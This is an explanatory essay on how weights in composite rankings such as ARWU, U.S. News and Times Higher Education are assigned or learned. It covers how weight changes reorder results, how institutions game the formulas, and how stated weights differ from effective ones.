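# Expert-assigned and learned weights in composite rankings, and who answers for them

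## How a composite ranking works and where its weights come from

A composite ranking orders institutions, teams or people by a single score that combines several measured quantities, called indicators. A university's graduation rate and a football team's winning percentage are both indicators. Magazines and consultancies publish composite rankings of universities, sports bodies use them to rank players and teams, and the U.S. government rates hospitals in much the same way. Every such score depends on weights, numbers that set how much each indicator counts. People can assign the weights by judgement, or an algorithm can learn them from data.

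Many people see the results without ever looking at the formula. *College Ranking Systems* (Barari, Newsom and colleagues, 2024), a review that the research organisation NORC prepared for Vanderbilt University, cites a survey in which 58 percent of college-bound American high school seniors had considered rankings to some degree. A companion review, *International College Ranking Systems* (Barari, Park and Paddock, 2025), adds that immigration authorities often consult rankings when deciding which foreign universities to recognise.

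### From raw data to a ranked list

The compiler of a ranking starts with raw data, such as lists of graduates, counts of papers or survey answers, and turns them into indicators. The compiler then puts the indicators on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the products and sorts by the sum. For $K$ indicators, the score of item $i$ is

$$S_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_K z_{iK}$$

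where $z_{ik}$ is the rescaled value of indicator $k$ for that item and $w_k$ is the weight. This is the linear score. The weights usually add up to 1, but only their ratios affect the order: doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the list as it was.

Standardisation rescales the indicators to keep one in dollars from dominating one in percentages. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes two common methods. A z-score subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Min-max subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. In the handbook's data on 23 countries, Finland's average of 10 years of schooling becomes a z-score of 0.26 or a min-max score of 0.59. The United States has the highest average, 12 years, which becomes 1.52 or 1.00. The choice of method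 matters most when there are outliers, because one extreme value widens the min-max range and pushes the other countries' scores closer together.

ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)*, which began at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003, has a simpler scoring rule. On each indicator, the top university gets 100 and each other university's score is a percentage of the top result. ARWU has only six indicators, so a reader can redo the sum by hand. The 2026 ranking placed Harvard first, Stanford second and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) third (ShanghaiRanking, 2026).

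| Indicator | Weight | Harvard | Stanford | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 10% | 100.0 | 46.8 | 75.8 |
| Staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals | 20% | 96.2 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 100.0 | 87.6 | 67.4 |
| Papers in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 100.0 | 91.4 | 74.5 |
| Papers in two citation indexes | 20% | 91.8 | 66.7 | 53.7 |
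| Performance per member of staff | 10% | 83.2 | 58.6 | 75.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 95.9 | 76.9 | 71.1 |
| Published total | | 100.0 | 80.2 | 74.1 |

The last row shows the weighted sums, rescaled once more so that Harvard's total is 100. The totals are therefore relative to Harvard's rather than to a fixed standard of excellence. If Harvard had a better year and nothing else changed, Stanford's total would fall.

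### What a change of weights does

*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve completely. A hiring committee scores three candidates on aptitude and experience, then ranks them by a weighted sum of the two scores.

| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience | Score at 0.6 and 0.4 | Score at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 95 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
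| B | 99 | 89 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| C | 84 | 94 | 88.0 | 86.0 |

B has 2 more points of aptitude than A and 6 fewer of experience. If aptitude has weight $w$ and experience $1-w$, A's lead over B is $6(1-w) - 2w$, or $6 - 8w$. The lead is zero at $w = 0.75$, and B ranks first when $w$ is higher. C trails A on both indicators, so it ranks below A under any positive weights, but it ranks above B when $w$ is below 0.25.

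A weight in a sum like this works as an exchange rate. If aptitude has a weight of 0.6 and experience 0.4, a candidate who loses one point of aptitude can make it up with one and a half points of experience. People who set weights are usually thinking of how important each score is, and the OECD handbook warns that importance is different from the rate at which one score makes up for another.

Standardisation moves the crossing point too. Chen and Jagadish leave the two scores on their original scales. If the committee first converted them to z-scores or min-max scores, B would need an aptitude weight of about 0.88 to overtake A. The experience scores all lie between 89 and 95, and standardisation gives that narrow range as much influence as the wide range of aptitude scores. A committee that announced weights of 0.8 for aptitude and 0.2 for experience would hire B on raw scores and A on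 standardised ones.

Changing the weights can also reorder universities in published rankings. With the ARWU scores above, MIT moves ahead of Stanford if the weights on alumni prizes and on performance per member of staff each rise from 10 to 19 percent and the other four indicators share the rest equally. *International university rankings*, Bekhradnia's 2016 report for Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute, describes three fictional universities whose order reverses completely when two of the three weights are swapped.

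### How people assign weights

Most compilers of university rankings choose the weights by their own judgment. Barari and colleagues, who reviewed five ranking systems in 2024, report that internal experts set the weights of both ARWU and the Times Higher Education ranking. The current Times Higher Education edition, *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), uses 17 indicators, with research reputation counting for 18 percent of the score, teaching reputation for 15 and patents for 2. Both reputation scores come from one survey of academics, so a third of a university's score depends on what scholars elsewhere think of it. Barari and colleagues found that some publishers gave reasons for changing a weight, but there was little rationale for the precise percentages.

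A more formal procedure is to ask a panel of experts. In what the OECD handbook calls budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points over the indicators, and the averages become the weights. The method works for up to about ten or twelve indicators; with more, experts struggle to compare them. An earlier edition of the handbook, from the European Commission, mentions a 1991 German exercise in which 400 experts weighted indicators of air pollution. Their answers were very consistent, although some experts came from industry and others from the environmental sector. In another procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two indicators at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. Eight indicators make 28 pairs. Seven comparisons would be enough to derive the weights, but the extra ones reveal contradictions, such as an expert preferring the first indicator to the second, the second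 to the third and the third to the first.

Surveys can base weights on the views of the public or the ranking's users instead of experts. QS, which publishes another large university ranking, says its weights follow students' priorities. Barari and colleagues could not find out how QS turns the answers into percentages, whether by an average, a median or a majority vote. Even with a survey, someone at the publisher has to choose that method.

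Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD handbook, but equal weighting is still a judgement about how much each indicator should count. If one category holds six equally weighted indicators and another holds two, the first category counts three times as much. Overlap between indicators can also give one thing extra weight. The handbook's example is a pair of indicators of how ready businesses are for the internet: the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, so equal weights might count one thing twice, but the correlation alone cannot show whether both indicators measure the same thing.

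### How algorithms learn weights

Regression is the most familiar method. It needs a measured outcome for every item, for instance each team's margin of victory in later games, and it finds the coefficients in

$$\hat{Y} = a + b_1 I_1 + b_2 I_2 + \dots + b_K I_K$$

that bring the predictions $\hat{Y}$ as close as possible to the observed outcomes, usually by making the sum of the squared errors as small as it can be. The coefficients $b_1$ to $b_K$ then serve as weights. When indicators rise and fall together, the data cannot show which of them deserves the credit, and the estimates become imprecise. The European Commission edition of the handbook also passes on a more basic objection: if a single number already captures the thing in question, nobody needs a composite. That is a fair point about describing the present. It loses most of its force when the outcome arrives later than the indicators,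 as next month's games do, because the ranker then has to predict it from what is already on record.

When nobody has measured an outcome, an algorithm can still learn weights from a record of which items should rank above which. Item $i$ outranks item $j$ exactly when $w_1(x_{i1} - x_{j1}) + \dots + w_K(x_{iK} - x_{jK}) > 0$. Chen and Jagadish use this inequality to map which weights produce which ranking, but an algorithm can also use it to find weights that produce a given ranking. Suppose the hiring committee insists that B is better than A. Then $2w - 6(1-w)$ must be positive, so the aptitude weight must be above 0.75. Each further pair can rule out more weights. Real judgements often conflict, so that no set of weights satisfies all of them. The algorithm then looks for weights that violate as few judgements as possible or that keep the violations small. A support vector machine is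 one way to do this.

A latent variable model needs no outcome or order. It treats every indicator as a noisy measure of one quality that nobody can observe, and infers that quality from the correlations among the indicators. In the version that both editions of the handbook describe, the value of indicator $q$ for country $c$ is $\alpha_q + \beta_q(h_c + \varepsilon_{cq})$, where $h_c$ is the hidden quality, $\varepsilon_{cq}$ is random error, and $\alpha_q$ and $\beta_q$ fit the indicator's scale. The weight of an indicator is then proportional to $1/\sigma_q^2$, one divided by the variance of its error, so an indicator with an error variance of 0.5 gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 2. Other latent variable models give each indicator a loading, a coefficient that shows how closely the indicator follows the hidden quality. U.S. hospital ratings relied on loadings for a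 time. An indicator with a high loading agrees with the others but isn't necessarily important. The same data can also yield different weights. The OECD handbook derived weights for eight indicators of national technology by two standard variants of factor analysis, a related method, and university enrolment got a weight of 0.02 from one and 0.16 from the other.

### Why a target has to come first

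Regression and pairwise fitting both need a target, something for the weights to reproduce or predict. In sport, the target can be the result of each game. Both teams accept the result under rules they knew beforehand, and the person who compiles the ranking doesn't influence it. New results come in every week, so anyone can test the weights on games that weren't used to estimate them.

There is nothing comparable for universities. Barari and colleagues found no explicit statement of what each ranking measures in the methodologies of U.S. News & World Report, the Wall Street Journal, Forbes, Times Higher Education and QS. The publishers write of the "best", "top" or "finest" colleges. Barari and colleagues also found no sign that the publishers had checked their scores against an independent measure of the same thing.

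University rankings could fit their weights to a substitute target, such as graduates' earnings, the choices of admitted students or another publisher's list. Barari and colleagues suggest a regression that tests how well each category of indicators predicts a measure of reputation. But whoever picks reputation as the target has already decided that a good university is a well-regarded one. An editor makes the same kind of decision in setting a weight, only later and more visibly. The OECD handbook says that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgements". This seems right for universities, but it is too strong for sport. Someone still has to decide that a sports ranking should predict games, but after that, weights that fail to predict them are wrong whatever anyone's values are.

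A latent variable model needs no target, but it assumes that one underlying quality produces all the indicators. Barari and colleagues ask whether a college's graduates do well because the college is great, or whether "great" is just a name for a college whose graduates do well. The indicators should move together only in the first case, so only then can their correlations be used to weight them. The reviewers think that current college rankings fit the second case.

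### Four questions for any composite ranking

A ranking is transparent to the extent that outsiders can see its data, weights and calculation. Published weights do not guarantee transparency. According to Barari and colleagues, Florian reported in 2007 that ARWU's results could not be reproduced from its stated method. In 2013, Docampo argued that they could, but that the published description was too ambiguous to show how. With learned weights, outsiders would also need to see the target and the data used to estimate the weights.

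Contestability is whether the people and institutions on the list can check a result, object to it and get it changed. Bekhradnia reports that Trinity College Dublin looked into a fall in its Times Higher Education position in 2016 and found that it had misplaced a decimal point in its own data, a tenfold error. Sultan Qaboos University in Oman had less information when it dropped about 150 places in the QS ranking in 2013. It asked why and learned that in earlier years QS had gathered figures from other sources and mistaken non-teaching staff for teachers.

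Stability is how little a ranking changes when the weights shift slightly, or when an algorithm estimates them again on new data. A small change in the aptitude weight would leave Candidate A in first place if the weight started at 0.6, but could displace A if it started at 0.74. An older measure of stability is the share of acceptable weights that give exactly the same order. Chen and Jagadish extend it to count similar orders in part. They caution that a stable ranking is not necessarily the most appropriate one. A bad set of indicators can produce the same bad order under almost any weights.

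Who answers for an unfair result depends on where the fault lies. In the Dublin and Oman cases, it lay in the data. The university in Dublin made the mistake and the publisher's checks missed it, while QS itself collected the wrong figures in Oman's case. When the fault lies in an assigned weight, the editor or panel that chose it can defend or change it. Nobody chooses a learned weight directly. One person may have picked the target, another the data and a third the algorithm, so an institution that objects to the result may have to find out which choice caused it before it knows whom to ask.

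## U.S. News college rankings: weights set by editors

U.S. News & World Report, an American news publisher, has ranked colleges since 1983, and its editors assign the weights. Each edition is named for the following year, so the 2027 edition came out on September 22, 2026. It covers nearly 1,700 colleges in several groups, according to Daily Voice's *U.S. News Releases 2027 Best Colleges Rankings* (2026). The national universities, which offer doctorates and emphasise research, get most of the attention.

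U.S. News names the people responsible for its rankings. Robert Morse, who started work on the rankings in 1987, developed the methods, according to College Consensus' *Best College Rankings*. LaMont Jones, the managing editor for education, now explains changes in the methods to the press.

### The indicators and their weights

The 2027 edition uses 17 indicators for national universities. The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026) reports that a new indicator, "earnings by major", replaced graduates' debt. The table gives the percentage weights in three earlier editions, which cover the large revision of 2023 and the formula that the 2027 edition changed. Pell Grants, which appear in two rows, are federal grants for students from low-income families.

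| Indicator | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation among leaders of other colleges | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Graduation rate | 17.6 | 16 | 16 |
| Graduation rate against prediction | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Graduation rate of Pell students | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Pell students' rate against other students' | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Graduation of first-generation students (two indicators) | – | 5 | – |
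| First-year students who return | 4.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Graduates who out-earn high school graduates | – | 5 | 5 |
| Debt of graduates who borrowed | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of graduates who borrowed | 2 | – | – |
| Spending per student | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Faculty salaries | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Students per faculty member | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Full-time faculty | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3 | – | – |
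| Class size | 8 | – | – |
| Entrants' test scores | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Entrants' rank in their high school class | 2 | – | – |
| Alumni giving | 3 | – | – |
| Research citations (four indicators) | – | 4 | 4 |

Student outcomes, from graduation rate to debt, made up 52 percent of the score in the 2026 edition. Daily Voice reports that they still make up more than half in the 2027 edition. Jones justifies the emphasis by saying that families are "increasingly scrutinizing the true cost and return on investment" of a degree. That is a reason to count earnings, but it doesn't explain why reputation should count for exactly twice as much as beating a predicted graduation rate.

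Spivey Consulting's *Understanding the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* points out that U.S. News does not publish everything that goes into each category. It adds that standardisation makes the stated percentages a poor guide to effective weights, meaning the share of the differences in scores that each indicator accounts for.

### A regression inside the formula

One indicator in the table depends on learned weights. U.S. News runs a regression that predicts each university's six-year graduation rate from factors including admissions data, the share of students with Pell Grants and spending per student. It then compares the actual rate with the prediction. Statisticians call the difference a residual.

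Suppose the regression predicts a graduation rate of 60 percent for one university and 96 percent for another, and the actual rates are 66 and 95. The first university does better on this indicator, although the second is far ahead on the graduation rate itself, which carries more weight. The second could beat its prediction by four points at most.

The regression here predicts a measured outcome, because colleges count their graduates. But the residual is hard to interpret as the college's own achievement, because it contains everything the predictors leave out. Both good advising and lenient grading would raise it.

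The regression also complicates the effect of other weights. A university that spends more per student gains on the spending indicator, but if the regression associates higher spending with higher graduation rates, the university's predicted rate also rises, and it has to graduate more students to keep the same residual. An administrator can't work this out from the published percentages without the list of predictors and their fitted coefficients. The editors still answer for the indicator as a whole because they chose the target and the predictors and decided that the comparison should count for 10 percent.

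### The revision of 2023

In September 2023 U.S. News dropped class size, alumni giving and three other indicators, and moved 22.6 of the 100 points of weight between indicators. Only about a quarter of that weight went to the indicators for Pell and first-generation students, whose combined weight rose from 5 to 11 percent, although news coverage presented the revision as a turn towards students from poorer families. Five points went to the share of graduates who earn more than a typical high school graduate, and four to research citations, which have no obvious connection with social mobility.

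In *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, Kelchen, a professor of higher education who also edits the data for the competing *Washington Monthly* ranking, saw the research indicators as a preview of what U.S. News might do with its rankings of graduate programs. He saw the social mobility changes as a slow move in a direction other publishers had already taken. The *Wall Street Journal*'s new ranking that year, for example, based 70 percent of its score on such measures.

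After the revision, some public universities rose sharply while prestigious private ones fell, according to Mainstay, a company that sells software to colleges. Tulane dropped from 44th to 73rd and Vanderbilt from 13th to 18th. Vanderbilt's leaders objected publicly, and Barari and colleagues later wrote their review for the university. Vanderbilt had an interest in the matter, but the review's points about missing rationales and error margins hold regardless of who asked for it.

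U.S. News also changed its data sources. Marquette University's *Marquette ranked 86th nationally in latest U.S. News Best Colleges rankings* (2023) reported that U.S. News now used only data that it could cross-check against a public source. In Kelchen's more qualified account, U.S. News still preferred figures that colleges submitted for faculty salaries, full-time faculty and the student-faculty ratio, and used federal data when a college declined to submit them. The federal figures were a year older and covered a broader group of faculty. Kelchen expected colleges to calculate which source would suit them better.

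The largest indicator, reputation, is not available from any public source. It comes from a survey in which college leaders rate other colleges, and fewer of them answer it than before. Kelchen gives response rates of 68 percent in 1989, 48 percent in 2009 and 30.8 percent in 2023, when the rate for national universities was 44.1 percent. U.S. News kept reputation's weight at 20 percent in 2023 while changing other weights. The people who still reply may differ from those who have stopped, and some have an interest in marking competitors down, though a low response rate doesn't prove that the answers are biased.

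### Earnings by major

The new 2026 indicator uses data from the College Scorecard, a federal database, on what graduates earn four years after finishing their degrees. According to The American Bazaar, the indicator compares graduates who studied similar subjects.

A ranking by average salary can reward a college for its mix of subjects. In an invented example, 80 percent of students at College A take engineering and later earn $95,000, while the rest take English and earn $50,000. At College B, 20 percent take engineering and earn $100,000, and the rest take English and earn $55,000. College A would rank higher because its graduates average $86,000 and College B's average $64,000, even though College B's graduates earn more in both subjects.

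The comparison by subject improves on a plain average, but the Scorecard's earnings figures cover only students who received federal aid, who can be a small part of the class at a wealthy college. Barari and colleagues warn against this kind of substitution, in which good data on one population stand in for data on another.

The debt indicator it replaced had been part of U.S. News's own case for the ranking. In *U.S. News Releases 2025 Best Colleges Rankings* (2024), the publisher described success partly as graduating students "with manageable debt". Two years later, debt was gone from the score. One argument for the change is that a graduate with high earnings can repay a larger loan. But a university that had spent money replacing loans with grants, in line with what U.S. News had said it valued, lost the credit for doing so. The change clearly fits Barari and colleagues' description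 of rankings as resting on concepts that each publisher defines for itself and updates periodically.

### How much of the movement comes from the method

In the 2027 edition, MIT, second for the previous five years, ended Princeton's run of 15 editions at No. 1. Elsewhere in New Jersey, Stevens Institute of Technology rose from 80th to 59th, and Rowan University fell from 169th to 191st. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026) says that MIT took the lead "following a methodology change". U.S. News & World Report's *MIT Claims No. 1 Spot in U.S. News 2027 Best Colleges Rankings* (2026) also mentions the methodology change alongside MIT's rise. Neither statement establishes that the new methodology put MIT first, because each edition also uses new data.

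There is a straightforward way to separate the two. Let $R(D, M)$ be a university's rank with data $D$ and method $M$, and use 0 for the old edition and 1 for the new one. Then

$$R(D_1,M_1) - R(D_0,M_0) = \big[R(D_1,M_0) - R(D_0,M_0)\big] + \big[R(D_1,M_1) - R(D_1,M_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of new data and the second is the effect of the new method. The only unpublished term is $R(D_1,M_0)$, the university's rank if the new data were run through the old formula. U.S. News could easily calculate these ranks for all universities and publish them with every revision, but it doesn't, so outsiders have to estimate them.

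The 2026 edition made almost no change to the method, so it offers a baseline for judging the effect of method changes. WTOP's *How did DC-area colleges score on the 2026 US News* (2025) found no dramatic changes in that edition. Georgetown stayed 24th and Johns Hopkins slipped one place to 7th. But Patrick Henry College in Virginia rose 29 places, to a tie for 107th, which surprised U.S. News's own staff. So new data alone can move a college further than Stevens or Rowan moved, although that is rare.

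A rough calculation of how much the new indicator could change a school's rank rests on three assumptions: earnings by major took over the 5 percent weight that debt had carried, U.S. News puts the indicators on a z-score scale, and total scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is about right if the indicators have an average correlation of 0.45. There are 422 national universities, according to a Stevens press release that Targeted News Service distributed. For this substitution alone to lift Stevens from 80th to 59th, its score on earnings by major would have to be almost three standard deviations higher than its score on debt had been. For Rowan's fall, the earnings score would have to be a little under two standard deviations lower than the debt score.

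A difference of two standard deviations is not unusual. A university that is one standard deviation better than average on debt and one worse on earnings has a difference of that size. A difference of three requires a university to be near opposite ends of the two indicators, which is conceivable for an expensive engineering school whose graduates borrow heavily and earn well. The substitution could therefore plausibly explain Rowan's fall and might explain Stevens's rise, but ordinary changes in the data probably contributed to both. Stevens cites gains in innovation, return on investment, social mobility and value, but this doesn't establish why it rose, because U.S. News publishes separate lists for innovation and for value.

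Ties make these changes in rank look larger than they are. At least five other universities share 59th place with Stevens. U.S. News rounds total scores to whole numbers, so a one-point change can move a university past every school in a tie.

A tiny change in score ended a run of 15 editions at the top and made headlines, and the change of method is a plausible cause. Princeton began replacing loans with grants in 2001, so it may well have lost points when the ranking stopped counting debt. But MIT's graduates also borrow little. Barari and colleagues say it is unclear whether the differences among the top three colleges are statistically significant, and no major publisher shows the uncertainty in its ranks.

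In 2023, U.S. News reassigned more than a fifth of the weight and dropped five indicators. Falls such as Tulane's 29 places were mainly due to the new method, since little that a university does changes that fast.

### The law schools' withdrawal

U.S. News also ranks law schools, using a different set of weights. On November 16, 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would no longer take part. Yale had ranked first every year since the annual list began, so nobody could dismiss its decision as a complaint about a poor result. Harvard followed the same day. Its law school dean, John Manning, wrote that the school "cannot reconcile our principles and commitments with the methodology and incentives" of the ranking, as quoted in Colleges4us' *How College Rankings Work and What Actually Matters*. Georgetown and dozens of other law schools joined them over the following months, and Georgetown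 University notes that several medical schools and undergraduate institutions also withdrew.

The objections concerned particular weights and counting rules. Heather Gerken, Yale's dean, criticised U.S. News for treating graduates on Yale-funded public-interest fellowships as less than fully employed. It also counted graduates who went on to another degree much like the unemployed. Gerken objected, too, to the 20 percent weight on entrants' test scores and college grades, which encourages schools to give scholarships to applicants with high scores rather than to those in need. The debt indicators left out loan forgiveness for graduates in low-paid public service.

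U.S. News answered within seven weeks. Its staff had talked with more than 100 deans and other representatives, and in a letter of January 2, 2023 they promised to count school-funded fellowships and further study in full. The new ranking appeared in May 2023 with these weights, in percent:

| Indicator | Before | From May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among deans and professors | 25 | 12.5 |
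| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15 | 12.5 |
| Entrants' test scores | 11.25 | 5 |
| Entrants' college grades | 8.75 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 1 | 1 |
| Employment ten months after graduation | 14 | 33 |
| Employment at graduation | 4 | – |
| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3 | 18 |
| Passing the bar exam within two years | – | 7 |
| Spending per student | 10 | – |
| Student debt | 5 | – |
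| Students per faculty member and library | 3 | 7 |

U.S. News gave the law schools much of what they had asked for. It cut the weight on test scores and grades from 20 to 9 percent, counted fellowships in full, and dropped the debt indicators. It did not add any weight for need-based aid, which it said would take more time. Reputation surveys still made up a quarter of the score.

U.S. News also kept ranking every law school, including those that had withdrawn. It could do so because the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, requires them to publish data on admissions, jobs and bar results. Yale, which had withdrawn, shared first place with Stanford in May 2023.

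Schools can contest published weights, and they can win. Gerken needed the published weights to name the rule she thought unfair, and other deans needed them to check her claim against their own figures. But U.S. News had no obligation to respond, and the schools that persuaded it to change were ones whose absence would have embarrassed it. A law school ranking loses credibility when Yale and Harvard publicly call it flawed. U.S. News could easily have ignored the same complaint from a school ranked 150th, and that school would have had more to lose from a quarrel with a publisher whose list its applicants read. Rowan, in a similar position, can ask U.S. News to correct a wrong figure but has no formal way to appeal the choice of earnings over debt. Students, whom the rankings are meant to serve, have even less say.

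Kelchen thought U.S. News was especially vulnerable to boycotts of its graduate rankings, because in most fields it depends on information the schools provide. He was surprised that colleges boycotting the undergraduate rankings had focused on withholding statistics rather than refusing to fill out the reputation survey. U.S. News can replace the statistics with federal data, but it has no substitute for the survey, which counts for 20 percent of the ranking. Starting in 2023, it made partial cooperation less attractive by excluding the ratings that a college's leaders gave other colleges if their own college didn't submit its statistics.

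### What a published weight encourages

Institutions can also use published weights to decide which indicators to raise. If a university can raise indicator $k$ by $\Delta z_k$ standard deviations at a cost of $c_k$, the gain in score per dollar is $w_k \, \Delta z_k / c_k$. A university that cares only about its rank will spend on the indicator with the highest ratio, which may have only a modest weight if it is cheap to raise.

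Before 2023, U.S. News gave the most credit for classes with fewer than 20 students. A department could therefore gain by capping a class at 19 instead of 20, though no student would have noticed the difference. Under Richard Freeland, its president from 1996 to 2006, Northeastern University in Boston studied the formula and worked to improve its results on the components, in part by capping more classes at 19. It rose from 162nd to 98th in that time. Some of what Northeastern did also improved the university, so it is hard to separate legitimate effort from gaming the ranking.

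U.S. News measured alumni giving by the share of alumni who donated, so a college gained more from many small gifts than from one large one. Barari and colleagues write that colleges disclose data selectively and shift money towards whatever the rankings count. Some colleges, including Columbia and Temple, have submitted false data.

Rules against gaming can themselves be unfair. Some law schools had funded short-term jobs to raise their graduates' employment rates, so U.S. News had good reason to discount school-funded positions. But the discount also applied to Yale's public-interest fellows. U.S. News later restored full credit, but only for full-time, long-term positions that required or used a law degree.

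Publishers can reply that rankings are sometimes meant to change how universities behave. If a weight of 11 percent on Pell students leads universities to graduate more of them, the ranking has done some good. This defence is strong for indicators that are hard to raise without real improvement, weaker for class size with a cut-off at 20, and weaker still for a survey in which competitors grade one another. Jones's broader defence is that the ranking offers families "transparent metrics" on outcomes, affordability and academic quality. The record partly supports this, because U.S. News publishes most of its weights, which made the criticism in this section possible.

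### Times Higher Education and self-citation

Citations present the same problem in global rankings. Four citation measures make up 30 percent of Times Higher Education's ranking, and academics can raise the count by citing their own work or their colleagues'. In *Protecting the integrity of university rankings*, Baty (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that using 17 indicators from three kinds of sources makes manipulation difficult. He also argued that papers per staff member count for only 5.5 percent, so there is little reason to publish large numbers of weak papers. He acknowledged that a small minority of institutions still try to manipulate the ranking.

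The company had already changed its weights once in response to citation problems. Until 2023, a single measure of average citations carried 30 percent of the weight. IREG Observatory's *THE World University Rankings Introduce New Methodology* records that the 2024 edition cut this to 15 percent and added three new measures. In *World University Rankings 2024*, Ross conceded for the publisher that critics had been right about some odd citation results.

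The new measures are harder to push up. One takes the 75th percentile of a university's papers by citation impact, so a thousand extra citations to one famous paper leave it unchanged. Another gives more weight to citations from influential papers, using an iterative calculation to determine which papers are influential. As with U.S. News's predicted graduation rates, an algorithm sets the weights within the indicator, but people choose how much the indicator counts in the ranking.

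Some critics wanted the publisher to remove self-citations. Baty refused, arguing that researchers who open up a field often have to build on their own earlier work. Times Higher Education has illustrated this with a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors that is one of the foundations of modern neural networks. The paper cites only four works, including one by the same three authors.

In September 2026, Times Higher Education settled on a compromise. Its *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announced a cap on self-citations for the 2028 edition and an adjustment to the research quality measures. A cap removes the reward for excessive self-citation without penalizing ordinary levels. Under a hypothetical limit of 20 percent of all citations, a university with 1,000 citations, 150 of them its own, would lose nothing. If 300 were its own, it would get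 credit for only 200 of those, and further self-citation would gain it very little.

Setting the limit is again a judgement, and universities whose researchers work in small, new fields have the most reason to dispute it, though they have about a year's notice. A cap does not stop researchers at different universities from agreeing to cite one another, which Baty also lists among the abuses. Academics can similarly trade votes in the reputation survey. Since 2024 the publisher has taken into account how many different institutions a university's votes come from, and Caddow adds in *A vote for diversity* that the publisher reserves the right to set an offender's reputation score to zero.

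The company also publishes more than one list. In *Same insights, less noise*, Baty defends the principle that universities with different missions need different measures, but also announces the end of the company's rankings of young universities and of online learning. A university that disagrees with a weight can look for a list that suits it better, but doing so does not change the weight.

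## Tests of published rankings: what the weights do and how much the order depends on them

U.S. News and Times Higher Education state their weights as percentages, and an indicator with a weight of 20 percent rarely determines a fifth of the result, although most readers will assume it does. An indicator separates universities only as far as their values on it differ, so its influence depends on the spread of those values as well as on its weight.

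Take a ranking that puts 50 percent on each of two uncorrelated indicators. Scores on the first have a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores on the second have one of 5. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

$$0.5^2 \times 20^2 + 0.5^2 \times 5^2 = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25$$

The first indicator contributes 100 of the 106.25, or about 94 percent, and the second about 6 percent. These shares are the indicators' effective weights. An editor who wanted equal influence could weight the indicators 20 and 80, or convert both to z-scores and keep 50 and 50. Min-max scaling might not be enough, because it gives the indicators the same range but not the same spread within it.

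### Correlated indicators

Most indicators in real rankings are correlated, which complicates the sum. The effective weight of indicator $i$ is then the covariance of its weighted value with the total score $S$, divided by the variance of the total:

$$e_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(w_i z_i,\, S)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

When two indicators rise and fall together, they add variance to the total that neither would add alone, and this formula splits that extra variance equally between them. The effective weights always add up to 1.

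Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a third of the weight. The dean standardises all three scores, so differences in spread no longer matter. But teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with both, so the effective weights are 23 percent for publications and 39 percent for each of the others. A professor who publishes a lot could fairly complain that publications count for less than the stated third.

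Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure, which they call the main effect. It is the proportion by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one held the indicator fixed. When the total rises in a straight line with the indicator, the main effect is the square of their correlation. In the dean's case it is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching, so teaching matters nearly three times as much. The gap is wider than with effective weights because fixing a professor's teaching score also removes much of the variation in the administrative score, and the main effect of teaching includes both reductions. For the same reason, main effects can add up to more than 1.

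They object to effective weights because these can be negative when an indicator is negatively correlated with the rest, and a negative share of variance is hard to interpret. The main effect also works for curved relationships. These are good reasons in general, but the choice of measure affects conclusions about particular rankings.

### Stated and measured weights in two university rankings

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to the 2008 editions of ARWU, the Shanghai ranking, and the Times Higher Education ranking, which then had six indicators. In ARWU, the stated weights were 10 or 20 percent, as they are now. The main effects, rescaled to add up to 100 percent, were all between 14 and 19 percent. The indicators weighted at 20 percent counted only slightly more than those weighted at 10 percent, because a university that does well on one ARWU indicator tends to do well on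 the others (the average correlation between indicators was 0.68).

The gaps were larger for the Times Higher Education indicators, which had an average correlation of only 0.24. The middle column below gives the rescaled main effects from *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a shorter account by the same three researchers, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo. The last column gives rough estimates of the effective weights, calculated by multiplying each stated weight by the indicator's correlation with the total and rescaling the results. These estimates would be exact if the six indicators had equal spread, but the spreads were probably somewhat unequal because the compilers divided each standardised indicator by its top score.

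| Indicator, 2008 | Stated weight | Share of main effects | Estimated effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of academics | 40% | 36% | 53% |
| Survey of employers | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Citations per faculty member | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Faculty per student | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| International faculty | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| International students | 5% | 7% | 3% |

The two opinion surveys had a combined stated weight of 50 percent. They come to 60 percent by main effects and about 63 percent by effective weight, so both measures support the researchers' conclusion that opinion counted for more than the publisher stated. Both also support their finding that faculty per student, the indicator meant to capture teaching, fell well short of its stated weight of 20 percent.

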